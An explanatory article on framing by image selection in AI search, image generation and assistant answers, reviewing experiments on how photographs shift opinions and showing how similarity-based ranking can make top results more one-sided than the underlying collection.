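# Framing by image selection in multimodal AI systems and how to detect it

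## What image selection is and where AI systems do it

Framing by image selection means shaping how people understand a subject by choosing the picture that represents it. Newspaper editors make this choice when they pick one front-page photograph from hundreds of shots of a strike or a flood. Software now makes it too. Search engines rank photographs, chatbots place pictures from the web beside their answers, and image generators create new pictures from written requests.

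The idea of framing comes from research on news and politics, and most of it applies to these systems. One large difference is that everyone who buys a newspaper gets the same front page, whereas two people who ask an AI system the same question may get different pictures, and neither sees the other's.

### Framing and bias

Scholars do not agree on a single definition of framing, as de Vreese and Lecheler note in *Framing Theory*. The most widely used one comes from the political communication scholar Robert Entman, who wrote in *Framing* (1993) that to frame is "to select some aspects of a perceived reality and make them more salient", in a way that favours a particular definition of the problem, account of its causes, moral judgement or remedy. Salient means noticeable, meaningful or memorable to the audience. Entman's example is the Cold War frame in American news, which treated a civil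 war abroad as a problem, communist rebels as its cause, their aggression as the moral issue and US support for the other side as the remedy.

A frame emphasises some things and leaves out others, and Entman holds that the omissions may guide an audience as much as the inclusions. Entman recounts the standard demonstration, an experiment in which the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky described a disease that would kill 600 people. When participants read that one programme would save 200 of the 600 for certain, 72 percent chose it over a gamble. When the same programme was described, just as accurately, as one under which 400 people would die, 22 percent chose it.

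Two photographs of an event differ in what they show, unlike two wordings of one fact. Suppose 4,000 people march through a city for three hours, and near the end a dozen of them smash shop windows. A photographer on a roof captures the whole avenue, with families, placards and no police in view. Another in a side street captures a masked man, broken glass and a row of riot shields. Neither edits anything, and both supply an accurate time and place. The roof photograph favours a reading in which the problem is the marchers' grievance and the remedy is to meet their demand. The street photograph favours a reading in which the problem is disorder and the remedy is more policing. The reading an image favours is its visual frame.

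People could disagree about whether the roof photograph is fair. The window-breakers were 0.3 percent of the crowd, but the owner of a wrecked shop could object that the photograph leaves out the only part of the day with lasting consequences. The camera's position already determines much of what a photograph conveys. A journalism textbook chapter, also called *Framing Theory*, explains that a camera too close to a crowd misses its scope and one too far away makes it look tiny. Words can also present the same event in different ways. *A Theory of Framing and Opinion Formation in Competitive Elite Environments* (Chong and Druckman, 2007) gives the example of a Ku Klux Klan rally, which political elites can present as a matter of free speech or of public safety.

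A writer can put both readings into one article, but a photographer has much less room in one picture. Arora, Yadav and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Modal Framing Analysis of News*, collected about 500,000 illustrated articles from 28 US news outlets and had AI models label the frames in the text and in the picture. On average, the models found 3.6 frames in a text and 1.3 in an image. In one example, the picture shows protesters holding signs with police nearby, which they read as a frame of public opinion and security. The accompanying article on immigration covers migrants' quality of life, the economy, crime and policy, so a reader who only looks at the picture gets a narrower subject. The averages are rough because they depend on the models' labels and a fixed list of 15 frames, but the gap is wide.

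Bias is a stronger charge than framing. In the 2007 article *Framing Bias*, Entman separated three meanings of "bias": news that distorts or falsifies reality, news that favours one side of a conflict, and the motives of the journalists who produce it. Entman proposed keeping the term for consistent patterns of framing that promote one side's influence in conflicts over government power.

A single photograph can frame a march, but on this definition it cannot show bias, because bias is a pattern, such as using the street photograph for every march by one party and the roof photograph for every march by its rival. The pattern need not be intentional. In *Media framing biases and political power*, a later article on news of the 2008 US campaign, Entman found that framing often favours one side despite journalists' best efforts. Because the definition doesn't require intent, it can also be used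 for software, which has no party loyalty.

Defining bias as favoring one side is less useful where there are no sides. If a system nearly always depicts a nurse as a young woman, nobody is contesting government power, but the output is still clearly lopsided. Such cases need a broader definition of bias as a systematic departure from a reference distribution, meaning the mix of images against which people compare the system's output. It is hard to decide what that mix should be, and much of the disagreement about biased pictures is about this choice.

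Entman observed that salience depends on the audience as well as the message, so finding a frame in a text does not prove that it influenced anyone. Experiments on readers are needed to show whether photographs influence them.

### Selection, fabrication and captions

Arguments about misleading pictures often conflate three faults. The picture may be fabricated, showing something that never happened. The picture may be genuine but the caption slanted, as when the same photograph is captioned "police clear rioters" in one place and "police break up march" in another. Or the picture may be genuine and the caption fair, and the slant may come entirely from choosing this picture over others.

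Fabricated images get most of the attention. In August 2026 Google added an image generator to Google Earth, which let people alter satellite images of real places by typing a request. Google withdrew the feature less than a day later, after users made what Hong (2026), writing in Fortune, called "taboo imagery". This was a problem because people trust Google Earth as a record, and an altered image is a false record.

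The street photograph of the march has no such defect. A fact-checker could confirm the place, time and camera and find nothing to correct, and software that certifies a file's origin would pass it too. A reviewer can find the slant only by looking at the other pictures that could have been used instead. This makes slanted image selection much harder to police than fakery, and easy to deny.

A picture from an image generator can be an honest illustration and still be slanted. A generated picture of "a protest" records no event, so it is not false unless someone passes it off as a photograph of a real one. But it has to show a particular crowd, in some weather, with or without police, and each of those details favours one view of what protests are like.

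### Three kinds of system

A retrieval system, such as Google Images, picks existing images from a collection in response to a query. Google Images keeps an index of pictures from across the web, scores them against the query and shows them in order of score. It can only offer what somebody has photographed and put online, so if every picture of a march was taken from a side street, no ranking could produce a view from a rooftop.

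A retrieval system gets much of its evidence from outside the picture. Google tells website owners that a page's content and metadata can greatly influence how and where its images appear in search results. It describes the choice of a preview image, the small picture beside a search result, as "completely automated", but site owners can influence it. In March 2026 Google clarified that it draws on two kinds of label in a page's code, schema.org markup and the og:image tag, according to Search Engine Roundtable's *How Google Search & Google Discover Picks Image Thumbnails* (2026). A publisher can therefore suggest a picture, but Google's software decides whether to use it, so either may be the source of a slanted preview.

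An image generator makes new pictures instead of searching a collection. During training, it learns what tends to go together from a very large number of pictures with descriptions. To make a picture, most generators start from random noise and turn it step by step into an image that fits the request. Different starting noise gives a different picture. Google has built this into Google Pics, a tool for making and editing images that became generally available on September 1, 2026. Google (2026) advertises that one prompt brings back "multiple variations". Requests are nearly always underspecified, meaning that they leave some details open. Someone who types "a voter" has not mentioned age, sex, clothes or country, but the picture has to show all of them, so the generator fills the gaps.

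The third kind is the assistant, a chatbot or AI search product that answers in text and may place images beside it. An assistant can draw on either of the other two kinds, fetching a photograph from the web or generating a new picture. It also decides whether the answer needs a picture at all, how many to show and which paragraph to put them next to. A single photograph next to a confidently worded paragraph about a politician looks like part of the answer, whereas people can see that a page of image results is a set of candidates.

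### Pictures in AI answers since late 2025

On November 21, 2025, OpenAI announced that ChatGPT would add more images from the web to its answers, to help people understand "well-known people, places, and products". According to OpenAI's *ChatGPT release notes* (2026), the images appear beside the relevant paragraph, and clicking on one shows its original size and source. Users do not have to ask for them. On January 30, 2026, OpenAI announced more visual responses, with small graphics for everyday questions and highlighted names that open a side panel of key facts and sources.

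Within days, users were seeing blocks of news stories as well. Search Engine Roundtable published screenshots on February 3 in *ChatGPT With Top Stories & More Visual Knowledge Panels* (2026) and wondered where OpenAI was getting the stories. The source matters for framing because the choice of image has the most political weight in news. On October 7, 2026, OpenAI introduced GPT-6 with what it calls Intelligent UI, which combines text, visuals and interactive elements and can choose the format automatically. The rollout reached paying users first and began expanding to free users a day later.

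Google's main equivalent is AI Overviews, the summaries at or near the top of its search results. Gemini models write them from indexed web pages, and AI Overviews serve more than 2 billion people a month, according to *Explaining AI Overviews* (Rijo, 2026). By the start of August 2026, Google's Top Stories had begun to appear inside them (Southern, 2026, *What Opting Out Of Google's AI Search Features Means Now*). Later that month, Google began adding custom visual layouts, which it had first offered in its separate AI Mode (Southern, 2026, *Google Expands Generative UI Beyond AI Mode Into AI Overviews*).

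Press reports on generated pictures in AI Overviews have sometimes merged two separate things. On July 14, 2026, Google announced that people would be able to create images inside AI Overviews from a text prompt. Kellett (2026), in *Celebrating 25 years of visual search innovation*, wrote that this would start to roll out in English over the following weeks. The same post introduced a new Google Images home page, a gallery tailored to each signed-in user's interests, starting with desktop users in the US.

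In mid-August, people searching for recipes found AI-generated drawings of the cooking steps in AI Overviews, though they had not asked for images. The recipe site Inspired Taste complained that the drawings oversimplified a dish with a risky cutting step and that people might think one of the cited websites had made them, according to Search Engine Roundtable's *Google AI Overviews With AI-Generated Images In The Wild (Test Paused)* (2026). Google had stopped showing the drawings by Monday, August 17. Robby Stein, a vice president of product at Google, called them a small experiment and said they were not part of the July feature, which works only when users explicitly ask for an image. Schwartz quotes the statement in *Google Search pauses AI-generated images within AI Overviews*.

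On November 13, Schwartz (2026) reported in *Google AI Overviews AI-Generated Images Coming Back* that AI Overviews generated images on request in some browsers, but in others replied that it could not generate images directly. Schwartz treats this as the return of what Google paused in August. If Stein's account is right, Google paused only the unrequested images, and it is unclear whether it ever withdrew the feature it announced in July.

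Whether the user requested a picture matters for framing. Someone who asks for a drawing knows that software made it and can reword the request. But when a picture comes with an answer about a recipe or a politician, the user did not choose it and may not realize that the system selected it.

### One picture out of many

Schwartz's report illustrates the central difficulty, which is that users can get different images and ordinarily nobody compares them. Derek Hobson got Google to draw the search marketer Wil Reynolds. Schwartz tried it too and got a different drawing, which looked more like Reynolds. They could compare results because Hobson had posted his on LinkedIn.

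For any given request, a system has a distribution of outputs, meaning the pictures it might return and how often it returns each. An image generator's outputs vary largely because of the random starting point. A retrieval system's outputs vary with such things as the wording of the query, the user's location and history, and changes to the index. A distribution can also be very narrow. If a search engine puts the same photograph first for everyone, that one picture represents the subject in every answer.

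Suppose one image generator, asked for "a protest in a city centre", shows disorder 80 percent of the time and a peaceful march 20 percent of the time, while another shows each half the time. A user who doesn't know which generator they are using asks once and gets an image of disorder. That result is only 1.6 times as likely from the first generator as from the second (0.8 against 0.5), so a user who began by thinking the two equally likely should now put only about 62 percent on the first. If the user asks five times, independently, and gets disorder every time, the probability of that is about 33 percent with the first generator and 3 percent with the second, so the evidence favours the first by more than ten to one.

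Few people ask five times. If a million people ask once, the lopsided generator gives about 800,000 of them a picture of disorder and the even one gives about 500,000. No recipient could point to anything wrong with their picture, since the even generator might well have drawn the same thing. Entman's definition of bias requires a pattern, and here the pattern exists only across all the answers.

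Anyone with access to a library can go through ten years of a newspaper's front pages and count how many show riot shields. Image search results show some of the alternatives to the first picture, though most people look mainly at the top of the page. But an assistant that places one photograph beside a paragraph shows none of the other candidates, and an image generator has not yet made the pictures it would show the next user. The company that runs the system may keep records of what it showed. Anyone else has to send the same request many times and count how often each kind of image appears.

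## How the choice of photograph changes judgements

A lopsided selection of photographs matters only if the choice of photograph changes how people judge the subject. Researchers test this by attaching different photographs to the same news story and randomly assigning each participant to one version. Random assignment makes the groups alike on average, so if their judgements differ by more than chance would explain, the photograph caused the difference.

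*Effects of Visual Framing in Multimodal Media Environments* (Geise and Xu, 2025) reviews 552 articles on visual framing and looks closely at 72 studies of its effects, published between 1979 and 2023. It groups the effects as sensory, affective, cognitive and behavioural, or roughly what people notice, feel, think and do. The distinction matters because a photograph can change how people feel about a subject without changing what they want done about it.

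### Photographs of war

Powell, Boomgaarden and colleagues (2015), in *A Clearer Picture*, chose a subject on which few people had a settled view, the conflict in the Central African Republic. Their 1,082 US participants rated their own knowledge of it at an average of 2.76 on a scale from 1 to 7. One photograph showed victims of the fighting, which encourages the view that other countries are obliged to intervene. Another showed belligerent militants, which encourages the view that intervening is risky. The researchers also adapted a BBC article into an obligation version, a risk version and a balanced version. Some participants saw only a photograph, some only an article, and others both, with the two sometimes agreeing and sometimes not. Everyone then reported their support for military intervention and how likely they were to discuss the conflict, donate, sign a petition or protest.

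Among people who saw only a photograph, support for intervention averaged 4.43 out of 7 for those shown the victims and 4.09 for those shown the militants. Willingness to act averaged 3.16 and 2.75, respectively. The articles on their own made no significant difference, except to support for intervention among readers who already knew a lot about the conflict.

Powell and colleagues conclude that pictures alone have stronger framing effects than text alone, but their evidence is weaker than this suggests. When they compared the two directly, they found that the photographs had a larger effect than the articles on willingness to act, but not on support for intervention. Each text-only group also had fewer than 60 people, about half as many as each picture-only group, so the study could easily have missed a modest effect of the text.

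When participants saw a photograph and an article together, the article influenced their opinion but the picture made no detectable difference. Support for intervention averaged 4.66 after the obligation article and 4.43 after the risk article. The picture mattered more for intended behaviour, but the evidence is mixed. Its effect on the four actions combined had a p-value of 0.14, meaning that a difference at least this large would appear 14 percent of the time even if the picture had no effect. Researchers usually want 5 percent or less. Only the intention to donate clearly differed, at 2.92 after the photograph of victims and 2.60 after the photograph of militants. The researchers conclude that words shape opinions and pictures shape intended behaviour, but the evidence for the second claim comes largely from donations.

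In another pair of experiments, photographs did change opinions about war. *The Impact of News Photos on Support for Military Action* describes a 2011 survey on the ongoing military involvement in Afghanistan, in which respondents saw a photograph of a soldier with either a child or a gun. Those who saw the child expressed more support for the war, and the effect was larger among people who described themselves as very interested in international affairs. Three years later, the researchers asked about the past intervention in Afghanistan and the then-current ones in Syria, and got very similar results.

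Both photographs could be accurate, since soldiers meet children and carry guns, but one suggests protection and the other combat. The effect was larger among interested people, which is surprising if one expects photographs to sway mainly those who pay little attention. The picture affected opinions here but not in the paired stories about the Central African Republic, possibly because participants there also read an article of more than 200 words, which gave them other information to base their opinions on.

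### Five news stories with interchangeable pictures

*Visual Bias*, by the economist Giulia Caprini (2023), reports the experiment that most resembles a photograph beside an AI system's answer. It used Facebook-style news previews, each with a headline, a few lines of text and one large picture. The polling firm Ipsos recruited a nationally representative sample of 2,000 US residents in July 2021. Participants read short summaries of five issues and gave their opinion on each. They then saw a preview on each issue and gave their opinion again by moving a slider.

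Each preview had the same neutral text for everyone. For each issue separately, participants were randomly assigned a picture typical of Democrat-leaning outlets, one typical of Republican-leaning outlets, or a neutral one. Caprini chose the typical pictures based on her analysis of about 300,000 US news photographs and on partisan coverage of the five issues at the time.

The table shows the gap in answers between people who saw the Democrat-typical picture and people who saw the Republican-typical one. A positive number means that people who saw the Democrat-typical picture gave answers closer to the Democratic position. The scale runs from -100 to 100 for police budgets and from -50 to 50 for the rest. The last column, calculated from Caprini's figures, is the gap divided by the standard deviation, a measure of how much people's answers varied.

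| Issue | Democrat-typical picture | Republican-typical picture | Gap in points | p-value | Gap in standard deviations |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Police budgets | Officers in riot gear, one holding a weapon | Overturned cars and flames at night, police in the distance | 3.77 | 0.002 | 0.09 |
| Iran nuclear deal | President Biden smiling, part of a US flag behind him | Biden tense, a pen near his lips | 2.05 | 0.025 | 0.07 |
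| Inflation | The chair of the Federal Reserve smiling in warm light | The chair looking down, a hand to his head | 2.39 | 0.039 | 0.08 |
| Covid measures | Anthony Fauci at a microphone, President Trump half cropped out | Trump smiling, a hand on Fauci's shoulder | 2.27 | 0.097 | 0.07 |
| Juneteenth holiday | Two Democratic senators | Two Republican senators | -0.27 | 0.751 | -0.01 |

For the police question, people read that state and local governments spend about $119 billion a year on policing, then said what they would spend. People who saw riot gear wanted a cut 3.77 percentage points deeper than people who saw burning cars, a difference of about $4.5 billion. This difference is the only clear shift in a policy preference. For the Iran and inflation questions, people forecast how likely Biden was to revive the 2015 nuclear deal and how likely inflation was to return to its pre-pandemic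 level within a year. Biden's expression in a photograph contains almost no information about negotiations with Iran, yet it shifted the Iran estimate by about two percentage points.

For Covid, Caprini measured how much people approved of the way public health experts had handled the pandemic in March 2020, and treated disapproval as the Democratic position. The gap was not significant at the usual threshold. There was no gap on Juneteenth, but those pictures differed only in which party's senators they showed, and a pair of smiling senators gives people little reason to support or oppose a holiday.

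On Iran and inflation, the worried faces lowered the forecasts by 2.3 and 2.9 points compared with the neutral picture, while the smiling faces made almost no difference. Both worried faces were the Republican-typical pictures, because a Democrat was president, so it's unclear from this experiment whether people responded to a partisan way of showing the subject or simply to a gloomy picture.

The size of the gaps also depends on the analysis. The main estimates adjust for many characteristics, including age, party, state of residence and news habits. When Caprini adjusts only for the opinion people gave before the preview, the gaps shrink to 2.90 points on police budgets, 1.58 on Iran, 1.75 on inflation and 1.03 on Covid, and only the police gap remains significant. Both analyses are valid because the pictures were randomly assigned. The police result holds in both, while the Iran and inflation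 results are better read as suggestive.

The experiment doesn't support Caprini's claim that, on police budgets, changing the picture had more than six times the effect of seeing the news preview at all. She divides the 3.77-point gap by 0.59, the distance between the neutral-picture group's average answer and zero. But zero on this scale means leaving the budget unchanged, not the answer people would have given without a preview. Every group saw a preview, so the experiment didn't measure the effect of the words.

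Caprini also concludes that slanted pictures push Republicans and Democrats further apart, because people react most to pictures that match their own side. This was clearest among Republicans, whose preferred police budget differed by 7.2 points depending on the picture. Among Democrats the difference was 1.4 points, which was not statistically significant.

The main test of this idea compares two arrangements. In the first, Democrats and Republicans each see their own side's picture, and in the second they see the opposing side's. The parties were further apart in the first arrangement on four of the five issues. But this would happen even if both parties reacted to every picture in the same way, since a picture of burning cars would push Republicans to the right in the first arrangement and Democrats to the right in the second. A stricter test compares the first arrangement with one in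 which both parties see the neutral picture. In that comparison, the gap widened on police budgets (p = 0.027), probably widened on inflation (p = 0.062) and did not detectably widen on the other three issues.

Still, the first result means that a Democrat and a Republican who each see only their own side's pictures end up further apart than they would if they swapped pictures. An AI system that guessed its users' politics and chose pictures to suit them would create the same situation.

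### How large the effects are

An effect of 0.09 standard deviations is small for any one person. If answers follow a bell curve, a randomly chosen person who saw the riot police would want a deeper cut than a randomly chosen person who saw the burning cars about 52 times in 100, compared with 50 if the picture made no difference. Kahneman and Tversky's rewording of the disease problem had a far larger effect, though people have no long-held opinions about an invented disease.

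The same effect looks larger across a whole population. If voters were split 50-50 on a proposal and all saw one picture instead of the other, a shift of 0.09 standard deviations would make the split roughly 53-47, a wider margin than in many referendums, provided the effect lasted until they voted.

On the same scale, the photographs from the Central African Republic moved support for intervention by about 0.26 standard deviations when people saw nothing else. That is three times the size of Caprini's effects, which makes sense because the conflict was unfamiliar and no text weakened the picture's influence. With an article beside it, the picture had no detectable effect on opinion. But that part of the experiment had only about 340 people per picture, and chance differences between groups of that size fall within 0.15 standard deviations 19 times out of 20. It could easily have missed an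 effect as small as Caprini's.

A larger replication supports this explanation. Powell, Boomgaarden and colleagues (2019), in *Framing fast and slow*, used the same photographs with 1,340 new US participants, all of whom saw a picture and an article together. This time the picture shifted support for intervention, by about a tenth of a standard deviation (p = 0.048). Participants could also give some or all of a 35-cent bonus to a Red Cross campaign. Those who saw the victims tended to give more, but the difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.071).

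P-values of 0.048, 0.039 and 0.025 are not strong evidence, because results this close to the significance threshold fail to replicate more often than clearer ones do. Taken together, though, the experiments suggest that a single photograph accompanying text shifts opinion by between zero and a tenth of a standard deviation, and that a photograph shown alone may have a larger effect.

### Attention, speed, emotion and memory

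Researchers offer four main explanations for why photographs influence people. Photographs attract attention, people take them in faster than words, they arouse stronger emotions, and people remember them better.

The evidence on attention is mostly about whether a story has a picture. Eye-tracking studies find that readers usually enter a newspaper page through an image. In Powell and colleagues' 2015 experiment, people rated an article with a photograph as more attention-grabbing than an article alone, at 4.22 against 3.95 out of 7. Attention could explain why a photograph draws readers into a story, but not why photographs of victims and militants have different effects, because the researchers had matched those photographs for how much attention they grab.

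*An Image is Worth 40.38 Words* (Ciccarone, 2025) tested speed more directly. It used one television report from Fox News, which leans Republican, and one from MSNBC, which leans Democratic. Both covered an April 3, 2024 court hearing about a Texas law that lets the state arrest and deport people suspected of crossing the border illegally. Ciccarone combined each network's pictures with each network's script and had AI-generated voices read the scripts to keep the delivery constant. Some of the 3,430 participants watched about 30 seconds and others about two minutes.

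The Fox pictures made the report seem about 0.2 standard deviations more Republican in both the short and the long clip. They also raised fear, anger and disgust, by 0.19 standard deviations in the short clip and 0.12 in the long one, but had no detectable effect on opinions on immigration policy in either. The Fox script shifted those opinions 0.07 standard deviations towards restriction, but only in the long clip and almost entirely among Democrats.

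Ciccarone also let participants donate part of a possible $25 lottery prize to a pro-immigrant charity. After the short clip, the Fox pictures lowered the likelihood of donating by 0.09 standard deviations. After the long clip, the effect was in the opposite direction and not significant.

Ciccarone takes this to mean that pictures work quickly through emotion, while words work slowly through argument. However, clip length is an imperfect measure of attention, because the first 30 seconds of each report were the host's introduction and the following 90 were a reporter's detailed explanation. People who watched the long clip therefore heard a different kind of text as well as more of it, and either could explain the words' greater influence.

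A separate analysis of the videos is consistent with the idea that pictures convey information quickly. Ciccarone trained a model on more than 15,000 political advertisements to predict the sponsor's party from the pictures or the words, then applied it to television news. Given only short excerpts, the model could still detect most of a network's leaning from the pictures, but it lost much of what it could detect from the words. The opening image held about as much partisan information as 15 seconds of speech, or roughly 40 words. The analysis does not show how much of that information viewers absorb.

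Powell and colleagues tested the role of attention more directly in their 2019 paper. Some participants listened to piano notes while they read, and clicked whenever a note was higher than the one before. Others expected to defend their views in an online debate afterwards. If pictures need little mental effort and words need a lot, distraction should make the picture matter more, and expecting a debate should make the words matter more.

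In the US experiment, half of this prediction held. The article's slant affected readers' support for intervention when they could concentrate, but not when they were also listening for piano notes. However, the picture did not influence distracted readers more than others.

A second experiment, with 1,249 Dutch adults and a story about refugees, supported only the half of the theory that the first did not. Its photographs showed either a young boy pulled from a boat or violent refugees crowding around a fence. Distracted readers were more likely to agree to donate to a charity for Syrian refugees after seeing the boy, but other readers showed no such difference. The effect of the words did not depend on concentration. Neither the picture nor the article had a detectable overall effect on whether people thought refugees were a burden on the country. Only 127 people agreed to donate, so the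 finding about distraction rests on the choices of a few dozen people in each group.

Emotion plausibly plays a role, but none of these experiments isolates it. In the 2015 experiment, people who saw only the photograph of victims felt more sympathy, and people who felt more sympathy were more willing to support intervention. Powell and colleagues note that they did not manipulate emotions directly, so they can't show that the sympathy caused the support. People inclined to intervene might also tend to report more sympathy. Ciccarone's results are another reason for caution, since his pictures aroused fear and anger without changing opinions on policy. If photographs do work through emotion, they seem to influence quick decisions, such as whether to donate, more readily than views on border enforcement.

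Memory is the least tested of the four. Psychologists have long known that people recall named pictures better than named words, and studies of television news find something similar. None of the experiments described here checked whether people who remembered the photograph better also changed their opinion more.

### Changing minds or calling up existing views

A sceptic could accept all these results and still doubt that photographs persuade anybody. On this view, a picture of burning cars reminds people of a worry about disorder that they already had, but gives nobody a new belief.

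*Media choice and audience perceptions* (Gasparyan and Sirotkina, 2025) provides some of the best material for this objection. The researchers collected 2,006 pictures that 393 US news outlets had posted on Twitter, now X, with stories about migrant caravans travelling from Central America to the US border. Left-leaning outlets favoured close-ups of women and children and avoided crowds, while right-leaning outlets did the reverse. Centrist outlets showed no particular pattern.

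The researchers then showed 2,089 people eight pictures each, with no headline or outlet name. Democrats rated pictures of women and children as the most accurate portrayals of events, and pictures of police, soldiers and people breaking the law as the least accurate. Republicans' ratings differed little between types of picture, except that they rated pictures of Republican politicians as more accurate than pictures of lawbreaking, by about half a point on a seven-point scale.

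People were also poor at guessing where a picture came from. Both parties tended to attribute pictures of migrant camps and close-ups of men to liberal outlets, but only pictures of women and children were more common there. The correlation between people's guesses and the outlets that had used a picture never exceeded 0.3, where 1 would be perfect agreement. Users' complaints that an AI assistant's pictures lean left may therefore reflect what they expect a left-leaning picture to look like more than the pictures themselves.

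Earlier studies reached similar conclusions. Powell and colleagues describe a 2006 experiment by Arpan and others in which photographs showing more conflict at a protest led people to judge the protest and the protesters more harshly, but only if the issue interested them. Powell and colleagues also cite Domke, Perlmutter and Spratt, who argued in 2002 that an image's effect depends on the knowledge people bring to it.

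A photograph can change judgements just by bringing one existing view to mind rather than another. Most people hold several views that bear on a protest, for instance that the police should keep order and that people have a right to march. Which of them comes to mind first can decide how they answer a question about police budgets. Caprini's participants stated their opinion before they saw the preview and were randomly assigned a picture, so existing views alone cannot explain why the groups then differed. Such an effect also fits Entman's definition of framing, which does not require a frame to supply new facts.

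The experiment on the Central African Republic is harder for the sceptic to explain, because most participants knew little about the conflict and a photograph with no text still moved them. The sceptic can answer that the photograph brought out general feelings they already had about suffering civilians and dangerous militants. That is probably true, but if those feelings count as an existing view, nearly any reaction can be explained by one.

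The objection limits how much effect one should expect a picture to have. A picture is unlikely to turn a supporter of police cuts into an opponent, and it will have little effect on somebody who sees no connection between it and the question. Gasparyan and Sirotkina leave open whether slanted pictures change how people understand an issue or only reinforce what they believe. Their survey could not settle this because it asked people to judge the photographs, not to give their views on immigration policy.

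### How long the effects last

Caprini, Ciccarone, and Powell and colleagues all measured their effects in the same session in which people saw the pictures, often within minutes. None measured them again a day or a week later. The second Afghanistan experiment took place three years after the first, but it showed photographs again and measured a new response. It is evidence that the result repeats, but it did not test whether the original effect lasted.

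The size of the problem depends heavily on how long a photograph's effect lasts. If it fades within an hour, a single slanted picture can influence only what people do straight away, such as donating or sharing a story. It would still affect a voter who asked an AI assistant about a candidate on the way to the polling station, but not one who asked a month earlier.

Repetition could sustain even a short-lived effect. If people look up a subject every week and see the same kind of picture each time, each new picture renews the effect. They may also come to assume that the subject simply looks that way. Gasparyan and Sirotkina cite earlier work suggesting that repeated images come to seem natural and objective, but they did not test this. The randomized experiments showed each person only one picture or short clip per subject, so they did not test repetition.

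## How search and retrieval systems pick images

Researchers chose the pictures in the experiments above, but in everyday use a retrieval system chooses them, usually in four steps. It gathers a collection, scores every image against the query, adjusts the scores using other information, and shows the few images with the highest final scores. Any of these steps can favour one visual frame over another, even if the system's builders weren't thinking about politics.

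### What is in the collection

A search engine can show only what people have photographed and put online, so it starts from selections that photographers and editors have already made. A march that ends in a clash attracts photographers, and many newspapers publish their pictures, while a quiet march may leave only a few snapshots on the organisers' website. A ranking that treated every picture equally would still reproduce that imbalance.

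The language of the query narrows the collection further. Makhortykh, Rohrbach and Sydorova (2025) point out in *Invisible in Search?* that search engines look mainly among pages written in that language and favour pages relevant to the user's location. Two people who ask the same question in Italian and in Serbian are therefore searching largely different sets of pages.

### Scoring pictures against words

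Early image search compared the words in a query with the words around a picture. Newer systems can also compare the query with the picture itself. One model turns the query into a vector, a list of several hundred or more numbers, and another turns each picture into a vector of the same length. Developers train the two models together on a very large number of captioned pictures, so that a picture's vector is close to the vector of its own caption and far from those of other captions. OpenAI's CLIP, released in 2021, is the best-known model of this kind.

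The usual score is the cosine similarity of the two vectors. For a query q and an image x, it is

cos(q, x) = (q₁x₁ + q₂x₂ + … + qₙxₙ) / (|q| × |x|)

where |q| and |x| are the lengths of the vectors. A score of 1 means that they point in the same direction. Suppose that the vectors had only two numbers each and the query came out as (0.8, 0.6). An image at (0.6, 0.8) would score 0.96 and an image at (1, 0) would score 0.80, so the system would rank the first one higher.

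A high score means that a picture resembles pictures that people have described in similar words. If the training captions used "protest" mostly for clashes and called peaceful events a "rally" or a "march", then pictures of clashes will score higher for the word "protest". The street photograph of the march described earlier shows riot shields and broken glass, so it is easy to recognise as a protest. The roof photograph shows a long avenue full of people, which could also be a carnival or the start of a fun run. A similarity score may therefore put the street photograph first, although the roof photograph gives a better idea of the day.

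### Adjusting the scores

Image rankings rarely depend on similarity alone. Besides the page's text and labels, a search engine can use the site's reputation, the picture's age, the user's location and what earlier users clicked. Search companies do not publish how much weight each factor gets. *From authority to similarity* (Pearce et al., 2026) compares Google Images with ordinary Google Search in several countries, using queries on climate change and biodiversity loss. It describes a shift in Google's system from the authority of sources towards visual similarity, which computer vision made possible.

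When a search system gives weight to a site's reputation, it favors the pictures that established outlets choose. Giving weight to clicks favors eye-catching pictures, and a picture that rises because people clicked on it then gets more clicks because it is higher in the results.

Some systems also adjust for variety. A common method, maximal marginal relevance, fills the list one place at a time and marks down any picture too similar to those already chosen. This helps with framing only if images with different frames have different vectors. Otherwise, ten photographs of riot police from different cities, angles and times of day could count as a varied set.

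A newer option is to give the best candidates to a vision-language model, which takes images and text as input, and let it choose. Seo (2026), in *When the Judge Acts*, tested this with 300 requests for scenes from ten countries. Each request came with three or four generated images, which people had rated from 0 to 1 for how well they matched the request. Picking at random would have averaged 0.730, and always picking the highest-rated image would have averaged 0.929. The images chosen by the small model Qwen3-VL-4B averaged 0.770.

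The model's choices depended heavily on the order of the images. It picked the first one in 49 percent of calls, compared with 28 percent if its choices had been spread evenly, and its choice changed on 60 percent of requests when Seo rotated the same images. When the request was for a Chilean family lunch, it picked whichever image came first, so the user would have received one rated 0.00, 0.50 or 0.83 depending on the order. Picking the image with the highest CLIP similarity worked better. But a larger model from the same family beat CLIP and showed almost no preference for position, so the problem comes from particular models, not the method.

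Seo measured how well images matched requests, not how they framed a subject, but the result also matters for framing. In a search system, the model would normally receive candidates in the order set by the previous step. A model that favours the first image would then tend to preserve any slant the earlier scoring introduced.

### Why the top of the list is more lopsided than the collection

Keeping only the top few results can magnify a tiny difference in scores. Suppose a collection holds 1,000 images of a subject, 550 with frame A and 450 with frame B. The similarity scores in each group follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 0.02, and the average for A is 0.01 higher.

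That gap is small enough that a random A image would outscore a random B image only 64 percent of the time. But the top ten images come from the far right of the curves, where the gap matters much more. About 1.5 percent of the A images, or roughly 8.3 images, score high enough to reach the top ten, compared with about 0.4 percent of the B images, or 1.7 images. So the top ten are on average about 83 percent A, although the collection is 55 percent A.

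The share of A rises as the system shows fewer images:

| Images shown, out of 1,000 | Average share with frame A |
|---|---|
| All 1,000 | 55% |
| Top 500 | 65% |
| Top 100 | 75% |
| Top 10 | 83% |
| Top 1 | 86% |

If scores are fixed, everyone who sends the query gets the same top image. In that case, the 86 percent in the last row means that the first image would have frame A for about 86 of every 100 similar subjects.

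A larger collection makes the imbalance worse. With 100,000 images in the same proportions, about 90 percent of the top ten would be A, because the ten highest-scoring images would come from even further out on the curves. This counts against the idea that a large enough archive produces balanced results.

The top results can favor one group even when both groups have the same average score. If the standard deviation were 0.025 for A and 0.02 for B, the top ten would be about 84 percent A. This could happen if one frame covered a wider range of pictures, some very close to the query and others far from it. An engineer who compared only the average scores would miss the imbalance.

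If another signal later added 0.01 to the score of every B image, the top ten would go back to 55 percent A on average. If it added 0.02, they would be about 24 percent A. A company could therefore reverse the frame that most people see by changing a weight slightly, perhaps for reasons unrelated to the subject.

These figures are illustrative. Real scores may not follow bell curves, and nobody outside the companies knows how much scores differ between frames on real subjects. The general point holds as long as one frame makes up a larger share of the highest-scoring images than of the whole collection.

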